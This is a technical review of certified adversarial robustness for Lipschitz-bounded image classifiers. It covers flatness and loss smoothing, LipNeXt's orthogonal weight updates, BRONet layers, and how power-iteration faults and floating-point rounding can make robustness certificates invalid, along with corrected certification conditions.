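Weight averaging should also suit a global Lipschitz bound, because the spectral norm of each layer's averaged weights is never larger than the average of the training weights' norms. The averaged model's margins may differ, however, and its final certificates need a bound calculated from the averaged weights. LipNeXt's Lookahead and orthogonal updates likewise need no second gradient.

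### Whether flatter minima would help certification

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) gives one reason to expect a benefit. It reports that SAM alone made ordinary networks more robust to ℓ2 attacks of radius 32/255 without reducing clean accuracy. But it measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, and those networks had no useful Lipschitz bound.

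A flat minimum does not supply a certificate either. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published formula that converts flatness into a robustness radius. In one small example, the formula implies that no perturbation shorter than about 0.03 should raise the loss by more than 0.0001, but a perturbation of 0.01 raises it by 0.0023. The paper derives a valid radius for the features that enter the last layer. Dividing this radius by a proven Lipschitz bound for the layers below, which GloRo already calculates, gives a radius for the input.

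SAM may also address the wrong problem. It reduces the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, whereas Lipschitz networks often fail to fit the training data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) describes fitting as the bigger challenge. In their follow-up to the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues added large dense layers, which raised certified accuracy without much overfitting. If limited capacity is the main obstacle, penalizing large gradients could make fitting harder.

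### Gaussian Loss Smoothing

The closest measured evidence for moving the weights comes from a different family of certified training methods. These methods set limits on every neuron, like BCP's boxes, instead of using a Lipschitz bound, and train on the worst logits within those limits. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses fixed numbers as limits. DeepPoly's limits are linear functions of earlier values and are usually much tighter.

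Loose IBP limits often produce better networks than tighter limits do, even though tighter limits should help training. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, attribute this to the shape of the loss. DeepPoly switches between two lower limits for a ReLU depending on its input range, so a tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump. The DeepPoly loss also has more poor local minima where training can get stuck.

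Their remedy is to replace the loss at w with its average over random weight changes:

L_σ(w) = average of L(w + v), where v is Gaussian noise of strength σ.

The loss averaged over the noise is provably continuous and has no jumps in slope, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. The amount of noise must still be chosen well, since too little leaves the poor minima in place and too much flattens the good ones.

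Balauca and colleagues estimate the gradient of the average loss in two ways. PGPE changes the weights by v and by −v, compares the two losses and moves the weights towards the setting with the lower loss. It needs no backward pass, so it works even when the limits are not differentiable, but Balauca and colleagues used 256 weight settings per update. RGS computes ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and averages them. Like SAM, it takes twice as long as training without smoothing, but its two passes can run in parallel, while SAM's second pass has to wait for its first.

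The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST for a small three-layer network when each pixel may change by up to 0.1. CROWN-IBP is a compromise between the other two methods.

| Limits used in training | No smoothing | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| DeepPoly | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

Smoothing helped the two tighter methods and harmed IBP. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, RGS raised the certified accuracy of a five-layer DeepPoly network from 53.2% to 54.9% and its clean accuracy from 65.4% to 67.9%. At 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached a certified accuracy of 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for plain IBP.

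PGPE took 304 GPU-hours to train the three-layer MNIST network in one experiment, and RGS was up to 40 times faster. Even so, RGS with DeepPoly needed 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, or about 350 GPU-hours over 160 epochs. DeepPoly accounted for most of that time, since smoothing only doubled it.

### Attack steps in certified training

Many leading methods in this family already include an attack. The method SABR finds an adversarial example and calculates the IBP loss only for a small region around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the adversarial example and the IBP loss for the whole region. Balauca and colleagues trained both on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network:

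| Method | Certified at 2/255 | Clean accuracy at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.4% | 54.9% | 29.1% | 1 h |
| SABR | 52.1% | 66.7% | 29.5% | 2 h |
| MTL-IBP | 53.8% | 67.0% | 29.6% | 3 h 10 min |

Training that took two to three times as long gave certified accuracy about seven or eight points higher at the smaller radius, but at most half a point higher at the larger one. Balauca and colleagues tuned SABR and MTL-IBP extensively and did not report an IBP run two or three times as long, so the attack may not account for all of the gain.

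*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) studies how few attack steps are enough. Training against a one-step attack can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists that attack but has almost no robustness to stronger ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this happened about halfway through training, and adding an IBP term prevented it. At 24/255, one of the paper's combinations of IBP with a one-step attack produced a network that was more robust under attack than one trained with a five-step attack, and it took less time per epoch.

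They also note that computing IBP bounds takes about as long as two forward passes, so this overhead is negligible only compared with that of a multi-step attack. A global Lipschitz bound requires far fewer operations, so in GloRo training the attack would be the main source of extra computation. By analogy with IBP, the GloRo term might also prevent the collapse of one-step attacks, since it limits how steep the network can become.

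### Why these results may not carry over

Smoothing helped DeepPoly because its loss has jumps. IBP's loss was already smooth, and IBP lost accuracy under both kinds of smoothing. The GloRo and EMMA losses are much closer to IBP's. A spectral norm never changes by more than the size of the change in its matrix, so K has no jumps. The EMMA loss is also continuous, and the GloRo loss can jump only where the predicted class changes, and then only if a third class sets the ⊥ logit.

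The gains from attack steps depend partly on how researchers certify the networks after training. Balauca and colleagues used MN-BAB, a slow verifier that divides hard cases into smaller ones and is much more precise than IBP. Training can therefore relax its limits and leave the verifier to prove robustness. A GloRo network, by contrast, uses the same global bound for training and certification. If an attack term let K grow or the margins shrink, the user could recover the lost certificates only by giving up GloRo's fast certification.

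The experiments also used small ReLU networks and limited the change to each pixel separately. GloRo limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, and its best networks use MinMax activations.

### An equal-compute test

Even if SAM or an attack raised certified accuracy, the same computation might achieve more elsewhere. A fair test would give each of these options the same number of GPU-hours, using the same loss and training images:

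- a network trained with the second pass for N epochs;
- the same network trained with one pass for 2N epochs;
- a larger network, with twice the computation per pass, trained with one pass for N epochs;
- the second option with weight averaging.

Each option would need the same number of tuning runs, and the tuning should cover the learning rate schedule, because a schedule designed for N epochs may not suit 2N. The test should report clean accuracy, and certified accuracy from converged bounds at more than one radius. For attack steps, it should also report accuracy under a separate, stronger attack, to show whether they add robustness that the certificate misses.

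Published results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a second pass would have to add to outperform a larger network. When Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets with EMMA, going from 6 blocks with 128 channels to 12 blocks with 512 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 64.4% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100. The larger network's blocks need about 32 times as much computation, or five doublings. If each doubling contributed equally, it would add about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The later doublings probably contributed less, so a second pass might not need to add as much in a network that is already large.

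A half-point difference is hard to detect with 10,000 test images, given the standard error of about 0.3 points estimated earlier for the EMMA comparison. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error would be about 0.14 points under the same assumptions. Each option would also need several training runs. A second pass would be worth the extra computation only if it beat both the longer run and the larger network by more than this uncertainty.

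## LipNeXt: margin training with orthogonal weight updates

A method that adds a second gradient pass has to outperform a larger network trained with one pass. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is such a network, with up to 2 billion weights. It keeps the EMMA loss but changes how training controls the Lipschitz bound. In GloRo and LiResNet, the loss has to keep spectral norms from growing. LipNeXt's weight matrices start orthogonal, and each update keeps them orthogonal.

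In LipNeXt, every layer below the last has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the factor L_h in the margin bound is 1. The bound becomes K_yi = ‖w_y − w_i‖, the distance between the vectors for classes y and i. The program needs no power iteration for those layers, and EMMA has no spectral norms to reduce there.

### Three ways to control the bound

Brau and colleagues group Lipschitz networks by where the constraint acts, which can be in the loss, in the layers or in the optimizer.

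| Method | What training adjusts | Where the extra work falls | Lipschitz bound of a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (GloRo, LiResNet) | The weights, without restriction | Power iteration at each update | Varies and has to be calculated |
| Reparameterized layer (BRONet) | Free numbers that a formula turns into weights | The formula, in every forward and backward pass | 1 by construction |
| Manifold update (LipNeXt) | The orthogonal weights themselves | The weight update | 1, apart from small numerical errors |

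A penalty is traded off against the rest of the loss, so it can lower the bound but can't hold it at a chosen value. Some penalties push weights directly toward orthogonality. Parseval networks, an early example, add the term (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only if W is orthogonal. GloRo acts on the largest singular value of each layer and doesn't require the other singular values to be close to it.

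A reparameterized layer fixes the bound, but its formula becomes part of the network, so training has to differentiate through it at every step. Manifold updates leave the network as plain matrix multiplications, but they apply to matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that works directly on convolution filters. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions.

### How BRONet builds an orthogonal layer

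BRONet's Block Reflector Orthogonal (BRO) layer starts from a free matrix V with m rows and n columns. Lai and colleagues turn it into the weight matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Multiplying a vector by V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ gives the part of it that lies along the columns of V. W subtracts that part twice, which reverses it and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so the length stays the same. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a).

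V must have fewer columns than rows, because with n = m the formula gives W = −I whatever V contains, leaving nothing to learn. A single BRO layer also can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because its W is always symmetric. For example, it can't represent a 90° rotation of the plane.

For a convolution, the program first applies a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. It makes each matrix orthogonal with the BRO formula, performs the multiplications, and transforms the result back. Two earlier orthogonal convolutions, SOC and LOT, use iterative approximations, which BRO avoids. In a small ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, an epoch took about three times as long with LOT as with BRO, and 11% longer with SOC than with BRO.

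The choice of n affects speed much more than accuracy. In a six-block BRONet on CIFAR-100, raising n from m/8 to 3m/4 lengthened each epoch from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes, while certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 39.7% and 40.2%.

BRONet mixes two methods. Lai and colleagues kept a penalty on the first layer, and on six more layers for ImageNet, because they found that more flexible control early in the network helped training. This is also why they combined their annealing loss with EMMA.

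### Updating the weights on the manifold

The set of all orthogonal matrices of a given size is called the orthogonal manifold. Let X be a weight matrix on it, G the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and η the learning rate. The ordinary update X − ηG would usually leave the manifold. Hu and colleagues first remove the part of the gradient that points away from it:

G′ = G − X·sym(XᵀG), where sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2.

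Suppose X is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and G has the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.2). The symmetric part of G has the rows (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2), and a step along it would stretch or shrink vectors. Subtracting the symmetric part from G leaves the rows (0, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0), which describe a rotation.

A straight step along G′ still leaves the manifold slightly, just as a tangent leaves a circle. With η = 0.1, the step in the example would lengthen every vector by 0.02%, and ten thousand such steps would lengthen it about sevenfold. The optimizer therefore follows the curve of the manifold:

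X_new = X·exp(A), where A = −(η/2)·skew(XᵀG′) and skew(B) = (B − Bᵀ)/2.

The matrix exponential exp(A) is the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Because A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), its exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with X.

The actual optimizer is a version of Adam, which uses running averages of the gradient and of its square instead of the latest gradient alone. The pseudocode in the LipNeXt paper goes from these averages to the exponential without the skew step that appears in the equations. Following the pseudocode exactly would break orthogonality, so a new implementation needs to include that step.

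### A shorter exponential

Computing a full matrix exponential for every layer at every update would take too long, so Hu and colleagues use only the first terms of its power series. They keep more terms when A has a larger Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column, calculated from the series, gives the largest error that one update can cause in a vector's length.

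| Frobenius norm of A | Last term kept | Largest error in length |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A²/2 | 0.00002% too long |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | A³/6 | 0.004% too short |
| 0.25 to 1 | A⁴/24 | 0.08% too short |
| 1 or more | Full exponential | None |

Only the shortest series can make vectors longer, which could invalidate a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1. A thousand updates with that series would lengthen a vector by at most 0.02%.

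The shortcut depends on small updates. Hu and colleagues argue that large networks need low learning rates anyway, around 0.001. But an update's Frobenius norm also grows with the width of the matrix. If an update changed every entry of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix by 0.001, its norm would be about 2 and the program would have to compute the full exponential. The shortcut therefore works only if most entries change by much less than 0.001.

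Each update adds at most five matrix multiplications, according to Hu and colleagues. One possible count is one multiplication for XᵀG, three for the powers of A, and one for the product with X. The added computation doesn't depend on the batch size. For a matrix of width 4,096 and a batch of 1,024 images with 256 positions each, five multiplications would add about 3% to the computation involving that matrix in the gradient pass.

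### Correcting the drift

Small errors from the shortened series accumulate, so at the end of each epoch the program computes a singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ, and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value to exactly 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X. The decomposition is slow, but running it only once per epoch adds little to the training time.

The other stabilizing step adapts Lookahead, an existing technique that replaces the weights every k updates with the average of the current weights and an earlier copy. Ordinary averaging would break orthogonality, since the average of the identity and a 90° rotation, for example, shrinks every vector by 29%. Hu and colleagues instead add up the matrices A from the last k updates, halve the sum and apply the exponential of the result to the earlier copy. In two dimensions, this rotates the copy by exactly half the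 total angle. In higher dimensions, the order of rotations matters, so the method is approximate, but the error is small when the updates are small.

They tested both corrections on a LipNeXt with 256 million weights:

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
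| No decomposition | 84.8% | 72.3% | 57.2% | 43.3% |
| No Lookahead | 84.4% | 72.4% | 57.4% | 43.5% |

Each correction adds 0.6 to 0.9 points of certified accuracy. These gains are two to three times the rough standard error of 0.3 points used earlier, so they are probably real but small. Lai and colleagues also trained BRONet with Lookahead, so the gain from Lookahead isn't specific to manifold updates. The ablation doesn't report how far the matrices drifted from orthogonality, so it doesn't show whether the uncorrected networks' certificates were still valid.

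### Shifts instead of convolutions

Matrices that mix channels treat every position in an image separately, so LipNeXt uses shifts to combine neighbouring positions. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Values that leave one edge return at the opposite edge, so the operation only reorders numbers and preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

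Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts them and multiplies by Rᵀ, so that different blocks can shift different mixtures of channels. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gives 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. Replacing the activation with MinMax lowers accuracy by only half a point.

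### Certified accuracy on small images

The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for models trained without generated images, with clean accuracy in brackets. LiResNet++ is the larger version of LiResNet from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, and its results come from a rerun by Lai and colleagues.

| Dataset | LiResNet++ | BRONet | LipNeXt, 64 million weights | LipNeXt, 256 million weights |
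|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.8% (81.0%) | 70.6% (81.6%) | 71.2% (81.5%) | 73.2% (85.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% (53.0%) | 40.2% (54.3%) | 41.3% (53.3%) | 44.1% (57.4%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.2% (40.9%) | 29.0% (41.2%) | 32.0% (42.5%) | 35.0% (45.5%) |

The smaller LipNeXt is about the size of BRONet, which has 68 to 75 million weights, and leads it by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size adds another 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 points. Most of the larger model's lead on the two CIFAR datasets therefore comes from its size, while half of its lead on Tiny-ImageNet comes from other differences in design and training.

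The LiResNet++ result on Tiny-ImageNet is a weak baseline. The original, smaller LiResNet certified 30.3% in its 2023 paper, so LipNeXt leads the best published LiResNet without generated images by 4.7 points, compared with 8.8 in the table. Lai and colleagues trained for a radius of 108/255, larger than the original's 72/255, which may have lowered the score at 36/255.

A larger LipNeXt can have lower certified accuracy at some radii. On CIFAR-10, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. AOL, an older network with nearly orthogonal layers, had 49.0% certified accuracy at that radius, but only 71.6% clean accuracy. As Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps fitting its training images better but becomes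 less robust on new ones.

Generated training images reduced the problem. With them, the network with 256 million weights certified 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 51.2% on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, and one with 512 million weights certified 81.7% and 55.2%. The 55.2% figure needs checking, because doubling the network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.0 points at 36/255 but by only 0.7 at 72/255 and 0.8 at 108/255, a less even pattern than in the other networks.

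### ImageNet accuracy and training speed

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the radii 36/255 and 1, so the two scores in each LipNeXt row come from different networks. The maximum training radius was 1.5 times the test radius. Times are in minutes per epoch on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Certified at 36/255 (clean) | Certified at 1 (clean) | Minutes per epoch |
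|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 35.0% (45.6%) | 14.2% (18.8%) | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 37.6% (49.3%) | not reported | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 40.7% (52.3%) | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 40.3% (55.9%) | 21.1% (40.2%) | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) | 17.8 |

When neither model used generated images, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 3.6 points higher than BRONet's. With generated images, BRONet came within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy using less than a twentieth of the weights, but its clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower. At radius 1, LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy was 8.2 points, but the only other model compared was LiResNet, whose clean accuracy was very low.

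The billion-weight LipNeXt took less time per epoch than BRONet, although it has almost 12 times as many weights. The 2-billion-weight version trained on two machines, and Hu and colleagues converted its time per epoch to the equivalent on one machine. BRONet trained for 400 epochs, which takes about 70 hours at the listed speed. The larger LipNeXt would need about five days for as many epochs.

Part of this speed comes from bfloat16, the 16-bit format that caused overflow in LiResNet. It covers about the same range as the usual 32-bit format, but with fewer digits and half the memory. BRONet's Fourier transforms produce complex numbers, which need two 32-bit parts each and so take four times as much memory as bfloat16 values. LipNeXt consists almost entirely of orthogonal multiplications and shifts, which neither enlarge nor shrink the values that pass through them. This probably explains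 why it trains stably in 16 bits. Hu and colleagues give no 32-bit time for LipNeXt, so it's unclear how much of the speed comes from the number format and how much from the simpler layers.

Hu and colleagues also tested LipNeXt at different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes, measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. They doubled the number of weights four times by widening the network, and each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points, raising certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped only up to 64 blocks, where certified accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 26.8% at 128. They describe the gains from size as non-saturating, which fits their results for width but not for depth.

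### Capacity and generated images

LiResNet++ had already shown how much network capacity and training data can contribute to a better result. In the *Recipe* paper, published at a conference in 2024, Hu and colleagues started from a LiResNet trained with generated images and changed one thing at a time. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
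| Original LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Add eight large dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Make the existing dense layers orthogonal | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Replace the added layers with orthogonal residual ones | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Improve the generated images and use more of them | 78.1% | 50.1% |

On CIFAR-10, added capacity contributed 3.4 points, orthogonal dense layers 2.2 and better use of generated images 2.5. None of these steps changed the loss. Factoring VVᵀ into LLᵀ, where L is triangular, and using L⁻¹V as the weights makes a dense layer orthogonal. An epoch took 32.4 seconds with these layers and 51.2 seconds with layers based on the matrix exponential, which reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

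The improved images came from a better diffusion model. Hu and colleagues scored them with an ordinary classifier and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Each training batch then contained three generated images for every real one. The diffusion models were trained only on the original training sets, but the classifier had been trained on 940 million other photographs, so the filtering introduced some outside information. Filtering with the new model added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

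Without generated images, LiResNet++ certified only 69.2% on CIFAR-10, less than the smaller LiResNet did with them. The benefits of capacity and data depend on each other. Moving from LiResNet to LiResNet++ added about three points without generated images and 5.6 with them, although the training radius also differed. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify, whereas without them a Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity on unusual images close to the decision boundary.

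### How much orthogonality contributes

Lai and colleagues compared different convolutional layers within the LiResNet++ architecture, using the same generated images and logit annealing loss throughout. At 36/255, the version with penalized convolutions certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 and 48.9% of CIFAR-100, while the version with BRO layers certified 78.3% and 49.1%. These 0.2-point differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and at 108/255 on CIFAR-100 the penalized version did slightly better, with 27.6% against 27.2%. The annealing loss doesn't explain the close result on CIFAR-10, since the penalized version also certified 78.1% without it.

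Making the convolutions orthogonal therefore barely improved accuracy at this size. The *Recipe* paper found a larger difference for the added dense layers, at 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Power iteration needs more rounds to give a useful gradient in large dense layers, which may be why the penalty works less well there.

LipNeXt's main contribution is probably that it makes much larger orthogonal networks practical to train. Its experiments can't confirm this, because Hu and colleagues didn't train the same architecture with a penalty or a reparameterized layer. They also didn't compare EMMA with another loss. The 256-million-weight LipNeXt leads Lai and colleagues' results with generated images by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, but the networks differ in loss as well as size, so this lead doesn't measure the effect of the optimizer.

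### Results from other groups

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed GloRo, EMMA, LiResNet, LiResNet++ and LipNeXt, and Matt Fredrikson is an author of every paper that introduced them. Evidence from other groups is therefore especially useful. Lai and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, reran LiResNet++ and closely matched several of the original results. With generated images, they also obtained 78.1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they obtained 38.4%, compared with 38.3% in the original. Their CIFAR-100 result was 1.7 points below the original. Brau and colleagues, at the University of Cagliari, describe LipNeXt's method in their 2026 tutorial but deliberately don't rank the networks they cover.

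The published sizes of the baselines are less consistent. Hu and colleagues list 51 million weights for LiResNet on ImageNet, while Lai and colleagues list 98 million. These figures seem to describe different versions, since the accompanying scores are 35.0% for the original and 35.3% for the LiResNet++ rerun. But the LipNeXt paper lists 83 million weights for LiResNet++ on ImageNet, the size Lai and colleagues report for its CIFAR version. We therefore can't reliably compare accuracy per weight among these smaller networks, although all of them are at most a tenth the size of the billion-weight LipNeXt.

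## Whether the certificate holds on a real computer

Theorem 1 makes any answer other than ⊥ a certificate, but it assumes that K is a true upper bound on how fast the margin can change and that the network computes its logits without error. The program that issues the certificates may violate both assumptions. It estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which can stop too early, and it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. Either error can make it certify a prediction that a perturbation within ε would change.

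### Spectral norms estimated from below

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. The earlier layer that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2, but the estimate after one round was 1.84. Suppose a two-class network consists of this layer and a last layer whose class vectors differ by (1, 0), so that the margin is 2x₁. The point x = (0.475, 0) has a margin of 0.95 and lies 0.475 from the decision boundary, so it should not be certified at ε = 0.5. With the true K of 2, the margin would have to exceed 1 and the point would be rejected, but with K = 1.84 it only has to exceed 0.92, so the program wrongly certifies the point. A second round raises the estimate to 1.99, which is enough to reject it.

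Waiting until the estimate stops changing doesn't prove that it is correct. From the starting vector (0.0001, 1), the first two estimates for the same layer both round to 1.00000. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.00001 would therefore return half the true norm. A random starting vector rarely causes this error, but a proof has to rule it out.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, starting from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller. Each round multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares every singular value and makes the largest one dominate. After n rounds, the program takes the Frobenius norm of the result and undoes the squaring with n square roots. For the same layer, the successive values are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* proves that every value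 is an upper bound, so stopping early can only lose certificates. However, the method needs the whole matrix. For convolutions, it works with one small matrix per frequency, which is exact only if the edges wrap around.

### Faults in the GloRo library

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in the program that Leino and colleagues published. The first is in its power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. If a layer's weights are very small, this constant can be larger than the length, which makes the estimated norm too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program's estimate was 0.0000094.

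To exploit this fault, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. But the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the best GloRo network. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images.

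The second fault occurs when all the logits are equal. The input is then on a decision boundary and the network should output ⊥, but the program set the ⊥ logit to minus infinity and certified the input at every radius. The third is that rounding can reduce the computed bound to zero when the weights are tiny. All three require unusual weights or specially chosen inputs, so they matter most when someone else supplies the network or the input. Tobler and colleagues consider the program good enough for training but not for certification in critical applications.

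### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what the code must do, and the verifier checks a proof that it does. They proved that if the program certifies a vector of logits at radius ε, then for any network with the given Lipschitz bounds and any input that produces those logits, no perturbation within ε changes the class. The verifier also checks the code that computes the bounds.

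The certifier uses Gram iteration and stores numbers as exact fractions. These would grow longer with every multiplication, so the certifier cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places after every round. It then bounds the effect of the discarded digits and adds that bound to the result. To get an upper bound on a square root √x, it uses Heron's method, which repeatedly averages a guess r with x/r. For √2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all above the true value.

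The verified certifier reached 95.40% certified accuracy on a GloRo-trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, 0.01 points below the original program. On a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141 (about 36/255), it reached 35.95%, 0.22 points below the original. Using a sound bound therefore reduced certified accuracy very little, but computing the bound on a laptop took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds.

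The proof assumes three standard mathematical facts: that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds, that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm, and that multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its norm. Users must also trust Dafny and its compiler. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its largest gap is that the proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in use rounds its calculations.

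### Rounding inside the network

The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven significant digits, and the 16-bit format, float16, keeps about three. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring float16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so exact logits of 1,000.2 and 1,000.0 both round to 1,000 and tie. Rounding also makes the network's outputs change in small steps, so two almost identical inputs can produce margins that differ by a whole step, which is more than the limit set by a Lipschitz bound for the exact network.

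In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, even for linear models with an exact formula for the radius. As a defence, they proposed calculating the radius with intervals rounded outwards, so that each interval contains the exact value. This protects the certifier's own calculation from rounding errors. A global Lipschitz bound is usually larger than necessary, and the excess might also cover rounding in the network.

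*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the certificate doesn't hold on a real computer. Murray, a co-author of the verified certifier, searched for false certificates on that certifier's MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. The search first finds a point where rounding changes the predicted class. It then moves back from the boundary to find the furthest input that the certifier still accepts at a radius reaching that point. It found 30 false certificates for each network in each of float16, float32 and float64 (which keeps about 16 digits). In float32, the radii were far too small to matter in practice, but they grew as precision fell.

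False certificates can also occur at the usual radii if someone tampers with the network. Murray added a bias of one million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output biases. This left the Lipschitz bounds unchanged because they depend only on the weights. But float32 numbers just below one million are 0.06 apart, so rounding removed most of the detail in that layer. Attacks then refuted the certificates of 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

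### The corrected condition

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. Let m̂(x) be the margin calculated from the logits that the network actually outputs. For each rival class, the new condition is

m̂(x) > Kε + E_x + E_ball,

where E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof compares x with any x′ in the ball in three steps:

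1. The exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_x.
2. The exact margin at x′ is lower by at most Kε, because the Lipschitz bound holds in exact arithmetic.
3. The computed margin at x′ is lower by at most another E_ball, so it is still positive.

The certifier finds the two error terms by following the rounding error through the network. If D is a bound on the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. β covers the layer's own rounding and grows with its number of inputs, the size of the values it receives and the coarseness of the number format. The certifier must also check that no value computed from an input in the ball can exceed the largest number the format can represent.

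The worst-case terms can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, the user can therefore also run the network in float64 and measure how far the float32 values differ at x. This measurement replaces most of the worst-case estimate at x, and measured activation sizes reduce the estimate for the rest of the ball.

### The cost in certified accuracy and time

Murray tested the correction on the same three networks and on GloRo-trained networks for two other tasks, HIGGS and EMNIST. HIGGS is a two-class physics dataset with 28 measurements per example, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 or 47 classes. All the networks are fully connected, use ReLU and run in float32. The table shows certified accuracy before and after the correction, and the time needed to compute the spectral norms once.

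| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, worst-case correction | Certified, with float64 measurements | Time for norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 5.5 s |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 19.5 s |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% | 192.4 s |
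| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 18.4 s |
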